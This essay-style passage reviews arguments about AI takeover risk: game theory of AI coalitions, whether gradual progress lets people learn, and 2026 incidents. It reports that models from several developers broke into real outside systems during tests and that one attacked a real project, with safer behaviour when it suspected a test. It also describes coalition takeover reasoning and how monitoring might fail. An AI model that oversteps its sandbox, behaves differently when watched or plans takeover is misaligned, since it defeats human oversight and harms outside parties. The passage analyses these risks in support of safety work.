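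Suppose two AIs each get a tenth of what they want while people are in charge, and would each get half after a successful joint takeover and nothing after a failed one. Each does better on average by joining if the chance of success is above 20 percent. With five AIs that share equally, the chance would have to be above 50 percent, and any of the five might report the plan instead. Larger coalitions are therefore harder to form, unless the AIs want the same things or are copies of one another. The AIs would also need to trust each other to share afterwards. People could discourage cooperation by rewarding AIs that report plots, but this works only if the AIs believe that people will keep their promises.

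Rivalry also affects the people who build the AIs. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with Harms that several similarly powerful AIs make the situation more dangerous, because competition leaves developers less room for error and less ability to invest in safety. This argument is convincing for the months before a takeover attempt, when companies decide how much testing to do. It applies less to the attempt itself, when an independent AI that defended people could be extremely valuable.

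### Does gradual progress give people a second chance?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will get only one chance to give a superintelligence safe goals. Clara Collier replied in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*, that this requires a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. If AI improves continuously, she argued, people can learn from earlier systems and will have "more than one shot at the goal". She complained that the book barely explains why there would be such a break. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the ability of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, but by then it had already spent years in that range.

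Harms thinks people can learn a great deal from weaker AIs and still have only one chance with superintelligence, which he compares to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers who try to deflect the asteroid will know a lot from earlier space missions, but if they fail, they can't try again. Similarly, people can learn useful things from an AI's failed takeover attempt, but they still won't have experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

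Harms also considers whether an AI might not act against people until it can win, a possibility Yudkowsky raised with Christiano. Harms is unsure whether this will happen, and accepts that a long period with weaker systems would help. He also objects to treating "continuous" as a synonym for "slow", since *AI 2027* reaches an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

In a reply to Harms, Clara Collier agreed that she had been wrong to say the book depends on a classic intelligence explosion, but she still thought it needed a "pretty radical discontinuity" to show that disaster was certain. She would have accepted a book that argued the chance of disaster was unacceptably high. She herself claimed only that people might be fine because progress is gradual.

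She also questioned what it means for an AI to be "capable of taking over the world", since this depends on the world as well as the AI. There may be a wide range of ability in which AIs are better than human experts but still can't defeat people who have other AIs to help them. What happens in that range would depend on how people respond.

Collier and another commenter then argued about whether Sable, the AI in the book's story, changes too suddenly. Collier said Sable wakes up overnight with new abilities and desires. The commenter replied that earlier AIs in the story had similar thoughts but were not clever enough to act on them, and that real models also improve through several technical advances at once. A third participant took a middle position, saying that Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring at the same moment. A more gradual story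 might have avoided this, the participant said, but the monitoring could also have failed because of an unrelated update that changed how the AI reasoned.

William MacAskill, another critic of the book, thought it skipped the most important period, when AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that people might first learn to control an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help control the next one, and so on. His argument doesn't require slow progress. His best guess was that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he put the chance of a much larger speed-up at 10 to 20 percent.

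One defender of the book replied by imagining a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day and concludes that there can never be a coup, because the army grows so slowly. The general's good behaviour with 100 soldiers reveals little about what he will do with 100,000. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on past behaviour alone. It is less effective against MacAskill, because on his view the ruler would also have other generals to watch the first, though they might have ambitions of their own.

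"The Problem", an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, said that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms humans at it immediately or very soon afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt objected, citing Go and chess, as he had in reply to Byrnes, along with mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender admitted that the wording was exaggerated, but asked whether a few years with AIs of roughly human ability would change the conclusion. Another critic thought three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely, because people would already have had human-level AIs to work with before they faced superintelligence.

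The same discussion explained more clearly what people can learn in advance. Suppose 24 things change when an AI becomes strong enough to take over. People notice early signs of 12 and predict another 6, which leaves 6 they never prepared for. If each of those 6 independently has an 80 percent chance of doing no harm, people have a 26 percent chance of avoiding harm from all of them. If each has a 95 percent chance, the overall chance is 74 percent. Gradual progress can reduce the number of surprises, but people can't rule out the rest by testing a weaker AI.

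Critics replied that a difference between two situations does not by itself make failure likely. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Anyone who argues that safety methods will probably fail has to explain which change would break them and why people could not have found the problem earlier. Deliberate deception by the AI is the most worrying possible explanation.

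### What people learned from the failures of 2026

In 2026, AI models caused several real incidents that both sides can cite. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

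CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported others at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Models from three developers failed in broadly the same way, which suggests that rival AIs may not make up for each other's faults.

In a separate incident at AISI in July, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said attacking would be harmful when AISI asked it separately. An AI's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do during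 a task.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test, and the replays can't show how much.

OpenAI made the largest known changes. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reports that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection and that its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can halt a job's output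 within 35 seconds of an order. Staff must write an evidence-based safety argument and pass a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.

These events support Collier's claim that people can learn from weaker systems. The models failed before any of them could take over, investigators learned a good deal about why, and at least one company stopped work and changed its rules within weeks. The review before internal use is especially relevant because many early-takeover scenarios begin with a model that only the company's staff can use.

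The evidence doesn't refute Harms's argument either. The models were reckless at tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing, so developers have practised on a fault that was fairly easy to see. A system that can stop an AI in 35 seconds is very useful once someone has noticed the AI misbehaving, but not if the AI behaves well until it can win. The dispute would be settled in Collier's favour only if safety methods kept working on AIs that can recognise tests and have something to gain from deceiving people. Nothing in 2026 tested that with an AI capable of taking over.

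The incidents also happened while progress was slow enough for a company to stop and investigate. OpenAI's second pause lasted eleven days. If AI were speeding up research fiftyfold, as it does in *AI 2027* by September 2027, eleven days of research would equal a year and a half at the human pace. A company with a lead of a few weeks might lose it by pausing for that long, unless its rivals paused too. Close competition makes it harder for one company's AI to get far ahead, but it also makes each company more reluctant to stop when its own AI shows warning signs.
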